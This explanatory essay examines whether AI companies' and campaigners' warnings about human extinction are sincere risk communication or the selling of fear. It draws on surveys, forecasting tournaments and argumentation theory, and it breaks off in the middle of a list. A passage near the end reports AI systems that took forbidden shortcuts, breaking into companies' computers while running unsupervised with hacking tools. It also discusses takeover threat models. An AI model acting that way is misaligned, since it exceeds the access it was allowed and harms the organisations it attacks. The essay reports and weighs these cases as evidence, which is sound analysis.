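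Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to build superhuman AI, and changed its purpose after he concluded that such an AI would be dangerous. They have no AI model to sell, but their book is a bestseller and their institute depends on donations.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, 27, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) also quotes his warning that these systems would be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources.

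In a passage quoted in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), Coxon wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt". He added that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press, but that he hears the same people express fear in private. If Coxon is right, these people are more afraid than they admit, which is the opposite of the sincerity version of the marketing claim.

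According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon objected that the companies' safety work cannot withstand the pressure to compete, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He did not call the safety work fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

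What he gave up is partly documented. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. Someone who cared only about money would have waited two more months, collected the shares and then published the same posts. He also said he was leaving the industry altogether, which may cost him more than the shares. But he kept his stake in OpenAI, so he would still gain if frightening talk raised the value of AI companies in general. (Critics have disputed the four months. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, mentions reports of about six weeks.)

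Coxon also gained a great deal of attention. His first post had 169 million views within five days, according to the software blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Coxon told ABC News that he had not been hoping for a big response, but he had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview, which it published 18 minutes before his posts. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked advocacy groups to spread the message, but in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) he considers Coxon genuine and calls this kind of preparation normal. Someone who believed that humanity was in danger would want people to hear about it, so we can infer little about Coxon's motives from the planning.

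### How colleagues and Anthropic's chief executive responded

Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who gave the estimate of more than 10%, added that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to find one. This is awkward for a company that wants to look like the careful guardian of AI. Two other researchers there, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". They all had reasons to stay on good terms with their employer, so their agreement would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had objected to the posts.

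Amodei did not object either. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reports that on 12 September he published a letter arguing that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Coxon called the letter "great". On 13 September Amodei told CBS News that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks, and told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

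Coxon and Amodei agreed less about the remedy. Coxon had written that the answer might include a temporary ban on making models more capable, whereas Amodei wrote that slowing down did not mean halting training. paddo thought that Amodei lost nothing by agreeing with Coxon and that his agreement changed nothing. That is slightly unfair, since Anthropic was about to sell shares and could not be sure that investors would stay calm. But Amodei accepted Coxon's description of the danger and continued to do what Coxon had resigned over.

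### Why some commentators still saw a sales pitch

In Jacobin, Richard Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe their warnings, but he calls the warnings criti-hype because he thinks they misdescribe the technology in a way that makes it look more powerful. He argues that a language model has no more inner goals than a thermostat, so a researcher who talks about its "goals" is only describing regular behaviour. He thinks the mistake is to treat these goals as real causes that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

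A machine that reliably resisted being switched off would be dangerous whether or not it wanted anything, just as a thermostat regulates a room's temperature without having an inner life. Seymour's argument is stronger against the assumption that a model with one unwanted habit will develop a whole set of others. That assumption needs its own evidence.

Kat Tenbarge, who writes the newsletter Spitfire News, calls such proclamations a "tried-and-true way" to build hype and influence regulation, and says they also terrorise the public. Amrith Ramkumar, who interviewed Coxon for the Wall Street Journal, told PBS News Hour that the resignation counts against this charge, because Coxon no longer had anything to gain from regulation. This is evidence that Coxon was sincere, but his posts could still have advertised the company he had just left.

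### What surveys of AI researchers found

Coxon and Hubinger might be unusual. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of people who had published at six leading AI venues. Responses came from 2,778 people, about 15% of those reached. One question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the average was about 16%.

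Other respondents were asked only about the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median answer was 10%, although losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. People in the flight insurance experiments made a similar mistake about terrorism. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight, but between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance at 10% or more.

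Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. But even if everyone who ignored the survey would have put the chance below 10%, nearly 6% of the researchers contacted (38% of 15%) put it at 10% or more. That is far fewer than the headline figure suggests, but too many to be just a few executives with shares to sell. The survey's organisers also have an interest, since they work for AI Impacts, a group once based at Yudkowsky's institute.

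In April 2026 Nature reported on a survey in which only 3% of researchers named extinction as their top worry. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5% for the probability of extinction, because the two questions measure different things. Suppose 100 researchers all think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 90% chance of flooding the world with false information. If each names the more likely harm as their top worry, nobody will name extinction, but the median estimate will still be 5%.

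The 2023 survey found both attitudes in the same group, 86% of whom said that the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. So a sceptic can fairly cite the 3% to show that most researchers have other priorities, but not that the other 97% think extinction is impossible.

Researchers also differ in how well they know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried. Perhaps the arguments persuade people who study them, or perhaps only people who are already worried study them.

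### Campaigners and their donors

*The AI Doomers' Playbook*, a spring 2023 Techdirt article by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, argues that campaigners deserve more suspicion than companies. She writes that Altman was at least using apocalyptic talk to sell actual products, whereas for people like Yudkowsky the panic itself is the product, the career and the source of income. In her parody of their pitch, only a chosen few can stop the AI, so frightened people should give them money.

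Campaigners do gain from alarm, which brings them donations, book sales, invitations and jobs. An organisation that announced the danger was over would soon have to lay off its staff. But by the same reasoning a cancer charity has a motive to exaggerate cancer, so the motive alone does not show that the danger is unreal.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's conduct only partly fits the accusation. In January 2024 it announced that its technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would concentrate on persuading governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. Someone who sells protection does not normally tell customers that it won't work. The institute kept asking for donations, now to pay for its campaign. But if the research on fear appeals is right, a message that offers so little hope of a remedy is a poor way to raise money.

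Many of these organisations have the same donors. Techdirt reports that a $10 million donation from Elon Musk launched the Future of Life Institute, and that his foundation supplied 3.5 million of its 4 million euros in 2021. The institute later received a far larger gift from the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin. In March 2023 it published a letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months. Musk signed the letter and, in the same month, registered xAI, a future competitor to OpenAI that a pause by the leading laboratories would have suited.

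Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, has given money to Yudkowsky's institute and to Bengio's LawZero, and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. He also led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, so two non-profits and an AI company that all warn of extinction share a backer. This doesn't mean that he funds warnings to raise Anthropic's value, since he worried about AI long before the company existed.

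### Chip makers, investors and open models

People who dismiss the danger often have a larger financial interest than the campaigners. Laboratories usually buy more of Nvidia's chips when they train bigger models, so a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's sales. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants stricter limits on selling those chips to China. In June 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and that Amodei thought AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie" in an interview. Fortune (2025) treats the interview as part of a larger quarrel between optimists and pessimists.

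Huang argues that developers should work in the open, where others can examine what they do. In a January 2026 podcast, he added that talk of the end of the world scares people away from the investment that would make AI safer and more useful. The argument is reasonable for ordinary faults. More money and more users helped make cars safer, for example, because engineers could learn from each crash. It works less well for extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

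The investor Marc Andreessen made a different case in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and compete, whereas AI is a machine that people build and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also asks what observation could prove the pessimists wrong. That is a fair question, but people who confidently predict that AI will be safe should have to answer it about their own view too.

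Andreessen applies Yandle's distinction between bootleggers and Baptists to the people who warn, and writes that anyone who receives a salary or grants to spread panic about AI is probably a bootlegger. By that test he is one too, since his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies and helped to launch the campaign group that opposes strict rules. He also appeals to fear in his essay, warning that China will use AI to control its population and spread that system abroad. He recommends that American companies, including some in which his firm owns shares, build AI as fast as they can.

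In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared "AI doomism" to an apocalyptic religion. He argues that a wish to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, not from intelligence. He expects engineers to make AI safe step by step, as they did with jet engines. He also thinks language models are a dead end because they do not understand the physical world and cannot plan well. In 2024 he said people should have some idea of how to build a machine smarter than a house cat before they worry about controlling a superhuman one.

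That last argument has weakened. Lambert, who regards complete extinction as too unlikely to be worth discussing, wrote in September 2026 that models were already superhuman at pursuing goals in mathematics and software engineering. But he agrees with LeCun that they have severe limitations elsewhere, including in intuition and creativity. He expects human bottlenecks to keep the gains from AI that works on improving itself smaller than insiders predict.

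While LeCun worked at Meta, the company released its language models for anyone to run, and strict rules could have made that impossible. He has since founded AMI Labs, which builds a different kind of AI and will look like a better investment if people believe language models are a dead end. Yet he dismissed fears of AI long before he had this company to promote, just as Amodei voiced them before Anthropic existed. If an early record counts in Amodei's favour, it has to count in LeCun's too.

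Critics of the industry have smaller financial interests. Bender and Hanna have a book to sell, and so does Weiss-Blatt, whose article answers the pessimists partly by quoting two Meta employees. Tenbarge writes that she got many messages from anxious people after she shared a sceptical thread about Coxon. Only paying subscribers can read her explanation of why they need not panic. Reassurance can be a product too, although a newsletter earns very little compared with Nvidia.

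### Agreement between people with opposed interests

Agreement is more persuasive when it comes from people who would profit from different answers. Hubinger works for Anthropic, Coxon had given up his shares in the company, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause the development of AI, so a wish to raise Anthropic's share price can't explain all three positions. People who dismiss the danger have opposed interests too. Huang wants to sell as many chips as possible, while Bender and Hanna want governments to restrain his customers, yet none of them thinks AI is about to wipe out humanity. Money alone therefore doesn't explain why some people believe the warnings and others dismiss them.

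People with different interests can still make the same mistake if they learned from the same sources. Lambert says his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic often find the companies' employees, especially Anthropic's, out of touch and full of "religious energy". He thinks anyone living in such an environment will end up with a distorted view of technical progress. He also says many of these employees bet on AI before almost anyone else and have repeatedly been right. Their record is a reason to listen to them, but it may also have made them too confident about what comes next.

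The ties extend beyond the companies. In 2017 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and disclosed that its head, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Christiano. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who is now Anthropic's president, and he later joined Anthropic. Christiano and Amodei both warn of a takeover, and they have probably discussed the subject for a decade. Each may have good reasons, but the second warning adds less evidence than a stranger's would.

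LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory in Toronto as a young researcher and later with Bengio at Bell Labs. The three men shared a prize for developing the same technology, but LeCun thinks the other two are wrong about extinction. Anyone who cites Hinton and Bengio as experts needs a reason to discount LeCun. His business interests are not enough, because he held this opinion before he had most of them.

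## Can anyone check a stated probability of human extinction?

We can't tell from the careers and investments of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun which of them is right about extinction. Many people who warn of it also state a probability, or p(doom), which seems like something others could check. In his September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it at more than 10% for the next decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares this with Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% and Elon Musk's of up to 20%.

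These figures don't all describe the same event. Nolan reports Dario Amodei's range of 10% to 25% as the chance that humanity is destroyed. But Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. Hubinger's figure also covers only ten years, while Amodei's has no date.

Anthony Ha, an editor at the news site TechCrunch, objected that Hubinger's figure was subjective and had no verifiable calculation behind it, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). Hubinger's post gave no calculation, so readers can examine only his judgement, though the number may still be right.

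### No past cases, no theory and no score

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident by counting accidents among similar drivers. Nobody can do this for extinction by AI, because it has never happened. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparisons people have used instead, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. They argue that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

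A good theory can sometimes make up for the lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often a very large one should strike. AI has no comparable theory, so people who try to calculate its risk have to guess the probability of each step towards a catastrophe and combine the guesses.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimated the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, in an essay contest that worked with a range of 7% to 35%. Readers of the online version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, argued about how to average uncertain guesses. If one expert puts the risk at 0.1% and another at 10%, the ordinary average is about 5%, but the geometric mean (the square root of the two numbers multiplied together) is 1%. The choice of average therefore changes the answer about fivefold without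 any new evidence about AI.

A forecaster's past accuracy is little help in judging their forecast of extinction. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of extinction in the next decade at 10% and an optimist puts it at 0.1%. Nobody could compare the forecasts after an extinction, and survival would barely distinguish them, because the pessimist gave it a 90% chance and the optimist 99.9%. If humanity survives the decade, a listener who had found the two equally credible should favour the optimist by only 53% to 47%.

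A long record on other rare events would hardly help either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the exact probability of every event, except that one of them never reports a figure below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better. The same rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible if it then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to round small probabilities up.

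Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such numbers, and should reject restrictions on AI development that seem compelling only if the risk is high. One of their readers replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) similarly write in *AI Risk Skepticism* that "hard to predict" does not mean "impossible to prepare for".

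### Why demands for protection can keep growing

Warnings of extinction usually come with a demand for some safeguard, such as safety tests, licences or a pause. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains why such demands are hard to refute. The paper is about computer security, but its argument applies to any protection against a future disaster.

A successful break-in proves that a computer system is insecure, but no observation can prove that a system is secure, because the attack may come tomorrow. This means that nobody can refute an expert who claims that a safeguard is necessary, in the sense that every system without it is insecure. A critic would have to show that some system without the safeguard is secure. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but the expert can always answer that nobody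 has guessed it yet.

By contrast, a single successful attack refutes the claim that a safeguard is sufficient. New evidence can therefore show that people need more safeguards, but never that they need fewer. Equal outcomes with and without a safeguard don't refute even the weaker claim that it makes people safer. For example, passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience unless a ship sinks.

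Herley illustrates where this leads with the advice to use a different password for every account. If each password is reasonably strong, following the advice for 100 accounts is as hard as memorising pi to 1,362 places.

Rules for AI could accumulate in the same way. Suppose a government requires safety tests to prevent an AI catastrophe. If nothing happens, supporters can credit the tests or say that the danger is still to come. If a model then breaks into a company's computers, they can ask for licences too, and after the next incident they can ask for a limit on the size of models. A year without incidents would not count against any of these rules. A company that sells safety tests could exploit this, but the rules would accumulate even if everyone involved were sincere.

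Herley proposes stating the conditions in which a safeguard should make a visible difference. For example, a company might claim that without a certain filter, at least 20 of every 100 attempts to get its model's help with a nerve agent will succeed. Testers can check this claim by removing the filter. If the company says only that a "sufficiently motivated" attacker will get through, it can dismiss any failed attack as insufficiently motivated. Measuring effects would also let a government compare safeguards and drop the weakest.

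Herley accepts that a demand may be justified even if nobody can refute it. Tests of a filter can show that it stops people from getting help with a weapon, but they can't show that humanity would have died out without it. AI companies are easier to prove wrong when they claim that their safeguards are sufficient, because one failure can refute the claim. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends improving security claims by revising them whenever somebody finds a counterexample.

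### A tournament of forecasters

A long debate between well-informed people might bring their estimates of extinction risk closer together, even if nobody can check those estimates directly. The Forecasting Research Institute organised such a debate from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it recruited 89 specialists in various risks and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and reasons that improved other people's forecasts. They could not yet score forecasts for 2100, so they also paid participants for correctly predicting what the others would say.

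The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the specialists put it at 12% or higher, and another quarter at 0.25% or lower. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% in a single decade would have been high even among the specialists, though they gave their answers before the release of ChatGPT.

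The specialists were not a random sample. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that about half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

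The wording of the question can matter even more than who is asked. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") put the probability of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees was surprised by the size of this effect, but thought it probably influenced the tournament's participants less, because they had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities.

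Four months of debate changed few forecasters' minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because nobody could soon prove them wrong. In support of this, the paper reports that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

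By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Individually, forecasters in both groups did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The specialists had given this outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other AI tests, the specialists gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

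The specialists therefore understood the pace of AI better, but this doesn't show that they were closer to the truth about extinction. On climate technology, the specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists in any field expect their own technology to advance quickly, which was right for AI but wrong for hydrogen. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and how much existential risk they expected, so we can't yet use accuracy to decide whose p(doom) to believe.

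### Pascal's mugging

Some sceptics complain that the loss from extinction is so enormous that even an absurdly small probability of it can look decisive. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the problem with a story about the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who chooses whatever brings the most happiness on average. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him extra days of happy life.

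Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger can and will do this is one in 10 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a million billion). If the mugger promised 10 quadrillion happy days, handing over the wallet would gain Pascal one happy day on average, which is what the wallet is worth to him. So the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal would now gain 100 days on average, so he hands over the wallet.

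The mugger succeeds because he made his promise a hundred times larger while Pascal's belief in it stayed the same. If the larger promise had made Pascal's belief two hundred times weaker, the offer would have been worth half a day and Pascal would have kept his wallet. The philosopher Peter Baumann thinks belief should weaken in this way as promises grow. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that a magician who can add 10 quadrillion days can probably add 1,000 quadrillion by the same magic, so the larger promise is hardly less believable.

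In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger uses extinction instead of magic. He tells a descendant of Pascal that a plague will kill everyone unless he buys the mugger a pint of beer, because the brewery needs another £2 to keep its vaccine factory running. The descendant gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance and the pint a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference, which together make one in a quadrillion. But if humanity survives, ten quadrillion people could live in the future, so he buys the pint because it saves ten lives on average.

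One response is to stop choosing by expected value when the probabilities are tiny. Another is to allow for mistakes in one's own estimate of what an offer is worth, as a friend advises Pascal to do in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022).

Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a discount for claims with little evidence behind them. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) introduces it with restaurants. Most people would trust 200 reviews that average 4.75 stars more than three reviews that average 5, because three reviews could easily be a fluke. Karnofsky likewise averages a claimed value with what experience suggests, and gives less weight to whichever is more uncertain. Suppose experience suggests that an action is worth about zero, give or take 1 unit. Someone claims that a new action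 is worth X units, but the claim is so rough that the error could easily be as large as X. The best estimate is then:

value after the discount = X ÷ (X² + 1)

After the discount, a claim of 10 units is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 units about 0.001, so a mugger's offer is worth less the more he promises without evidence. Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei to write up the mathematics ten years before Amodei co-founded Anthropic.

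*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* replies that Karnofsky's formula assumes much of what it seems to prove, because it treats very large values as practically impossible from the start. Some cheap measures against extinction look valuable. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes about once in a hundred million years, or a one-in-a-million chance per century. Searches that cost roughly $100 million ruled out an imminent impact, at about $10,000 for each life saved on average. That probability is also tiny, but it is based on evidence about past impacts rather than a stranger's word.

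People who warn about AI can also say that their probabilities are too large for the comparison with Pascal's mugger to fit. Refusing to board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing is ordinary caution. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million deaths on average, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% means about 30 million, without counting anyone not yet born.

This is a good answer about the danger, but whether an appeal for money is justified depends on how much the money would reduce that danger. If a $100 donation lowers the chance of extinction by one in a quadrillion, the appeal is justified only by counting quadrillions of future people, even if the danger is 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a 1% risk to billions of people would justify drastic measures, so governments should demand more than a guess before they act on such a number.

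### What people can still check

A forecast of extinction rests on beliefs about what would happen beforehand, and people can check some of those. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that companies will build superhuman AI within a decade, a 40% chance that it would then pursue goals nobody intended, and a 50% chance that people would fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives 10%. If the forecaster publishes this reasoning, a critic can say which number seems wrong. If companies do build superhuman AI, the estimate should rise to 20%, unless the forecaster has also learned something about the other steps.

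Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their evidence and methods in this way, and would rather they predicted AI milestones than extinction. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends using probabilities in policy because they let people track who is usually right about AI's progress.

But milestones need careful definitions. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this as performance on graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

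Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together specialists who feared AI and sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both groups looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. The answer to one of the best questions would, on average, narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point. The two sides disagree mainly about what happens after 2030, so earlier events can't do much to settle their argument.

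By late 2026, the answers to the questions about the pace of AI up to 2025 had favoured people who expected fast progress. The tournament's next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

Incidents are another check, because each one favours whoever thought it more likely beforehand. In December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* based an argument on the fact that nobody had seen AI work strategically against its makers. The break-ins at Hugging Face and Modal Labs happened the next summer, and Anthropic said that its models had hacked three organisations, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. People who fear AI had long predicted that it would take forbidden shortcuts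 to a goal, so these break-ins count in their favour.

Sceptics can reply that the break-ins happened in unusual conditions. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport says the systems had hacking tools, few safeguards and days to run without supervision. He adds that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of ordinary programming agents and found no severe incident. The break-ins show that AI can get out of control in such conditions, but not that it would resist being switched off, since the system that attacked Hugging Face was still trying to do well on a test that people had given it.

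Amodei has made at least one prediction with a deadline. In September he warned that swarms of AI agents would be capable of taking over the internet in six months to a year, or between March and September 2027 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). If no takeover happens by then, he could still say that AI was capable of one but nobody let it try. To rule out that excuse, he would have to name a test now that outsiders could run, like the tests that the British government's testers ran on Mythos's hacking skills.

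## How can a listener tell sound risk communication from the selling of fear?

Nobody can check a probability of extinction directly, but a listener can examine how a speaker argues from the danger to the recommended response. A doctor who tells a patient to eat less salt because it raises blood pressure appeals to fear, and so does a company that says hackers will ruin any business without its software. To tell them apart, the listener has to look at the evidence for the danger and the case for the remedy.

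### When fear is a good reason to act

Logic textbooks have usually treated appeals to fear as mistakes in reasoning. The philosopher Douglas Walton thought this was too simple. In *Scare Tactics* (2000), the first book on the subject, he argued that such appeals are a form of practical reasoning, in which the speaker says that an action will lead to an outcome the listener fears and concludes that the listener should avoid the action. The salt warning, Walton's own example, is a good argument of this kind.

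In Walton's view, an appeal to fear is in trouble only if it has no good answer to certain "critical questions". Walton, in *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences*, lists questions for arguments about bad consequences and for choosing a means to an end. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) adapts others about fear from a book he wrote with two colleagues. In plain words, they are:

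- How likely is the bad outcome, and what is the evidence for it?
- Why is it bad, and for whom?
- Would the recommended action prevent it?
- Can people actually carry out the action?
- Would something else work as well or better?
- What else would the action cause, and would it get in the way of other things people want?

Most of these questions are about the remedy. Simpson (2017), in *Appeal to fear in health care*, shows why the remedy matters by comparing two messages that each warn of a danger and offer a way to avoid it. Anti-smoking campaigns tell people that smoking kills and that they should stop, and there is good evidence for both the danger and the remedy. Smoking kills about half of long-term smokers, and a fifty-year study of British doctors found that stopping at 60 added about three years of life and stopping at 30 about ten. Some chiropractors warn patients about "subluxations",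 supposed misalignments of the spine, and offer treatment for them, but there is no good evidence for the disorder or the treatment. Simpson works in a university chiropractic department, so this criticism is more credible than it would be from a competitor.

Simpson calls an appeal to fear fallacious if its premises are false, as when somebody tells parents that vaccines cause autism. Walton used the word more narrowly. *Scare Tactics*, a review of his book by Snoeck Henkemans (2001), explains that an appeal without good answers to the questions is merely weak. It is fallacious if the error or deception is so serious that it stops the conversation from achieving its purpose. A security salesman who has no figures for how well his product works has a weak argument. If he says that only people who don't care about their customers would ask for figures, he is also trying to stop the buyer from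 finding out. A parent who sincerely repeats the vaccine claim is wrong, but isn't necessarily deceiving anyone.

Walton also thought that the same words could be acceptable in one kind of conversation and not in another. A union may reasonably threaten to strike during pay negotiations, but a threat is out of place in a discussion about whether a claim is true. A conversation's purpose can also change. Legislators debating a dam are likely to make a better decision if they stop to question engineers. But suppose an AI company invites officials to hear the results of its safety tests, then offers to sell them early access to the model. The results may be sound, but the officials are now in a sales meeting and should ask different questions.

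Someone making a threat, unlike someone giving a warning, promises to cause the harm if the listener doesn't comply. Sam Altman's imaginary bomber is making a threat. An AI company that says superhuman AI might kill everyone is giving a warning, since it doesn't promise to cause that harm if people refuse to buy its products. Snoeck Henkemans complains that Walton makes this distinction but offers no separate questions for threats and warnings. If the speaker could cause the harm, an obvious extra question is why he doesn't just refrain from causing it.

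### Informing and persuading

People who study risk communication expect more than an argument with no obvious holes. In 1995 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described how experts had slowly learned what the public needed from them. At first they thought it was enough to get the numbers right. Then they tried announcing the numbers, explaining them, comparing them with risks people already accepted, and showing people that they were getting a good deal, which is where much marketing stops. Eventually they learned to treat the public with respect and as partners in the decision.

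In a 2020 Nature article, Michael Blastland, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and three colleagues set out five rules for communicating evidence. The mathematics magazine Plus lists them: inform rather than persuade, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and protect people against misinformation in advance. Giving equal time to a doctor who says smoking causes cancer and one who denies it would be false balance. In extracts reproduced by Curry (2020), Blastland and his colleagues also ask whether experts in the Covid-19 pandemic had always been open about their conflicts of interest, inconvenient data and their own values.

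Their approach draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that speakers should aim to be trustworthy rather than trusted, since a confidence trickster is also good at being trusted. She says trustworthy speakers practise "intelligent transparency", giving people information they can find, understand, use and check. A company that publishes 244 pages about a model but leaves out the number experts need is transparent only in a weaker sense.

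Speakers sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear the public will trust them less if they admit it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens in five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. The uncertainty was given either as a numerical range or only in words, as a statement that the true figure might be higher or lower. One experiment ran on the BBC News website.

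People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes that giving a range makes people less confident in the number, as it should, without making them lose trust in the source. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021), a later study of Covid-19 statistics with 10,519 people in several countries, found much the same for numerical ranges.

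Balanced messages don't seem to reduce trust much either. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge group that Spiegelhalter chaired, has tested persuasive messages against balanced versions of the same information. In one such study, summarised by The Communication Initiative, people found the balanced messages no less trustworthy than the persuasive ones, and apparently more so. The main drawback was that balanced messages are longer and can be harder to read.

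If admitting uncertainty barely reduces the public's trust, a speaker can't easily justify hiding it as a way to keep that trust. But a dishonest speaker can then admit uncertainty as easily as an honest one, so leaving out a range should raise suspicion more than giving one should raise trust. The experiments used figures such as migration statistics, for which researchers can often calculate a margin of error. Dario Amodei's range of 10% to 25% for the destruction of humanity looks similar but doesn't come from such a calculation.

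### Six questions for a frightening message

Walton's questions and the rules for communicating evidence can be combined into a short list that a listener could use on an advert, a speech or a report:

- **Is the threat specific?** "Attackers could use this flaw to read your customers' passwords" tells a bank what to look for, whereas "AI could destroy your business" does not.
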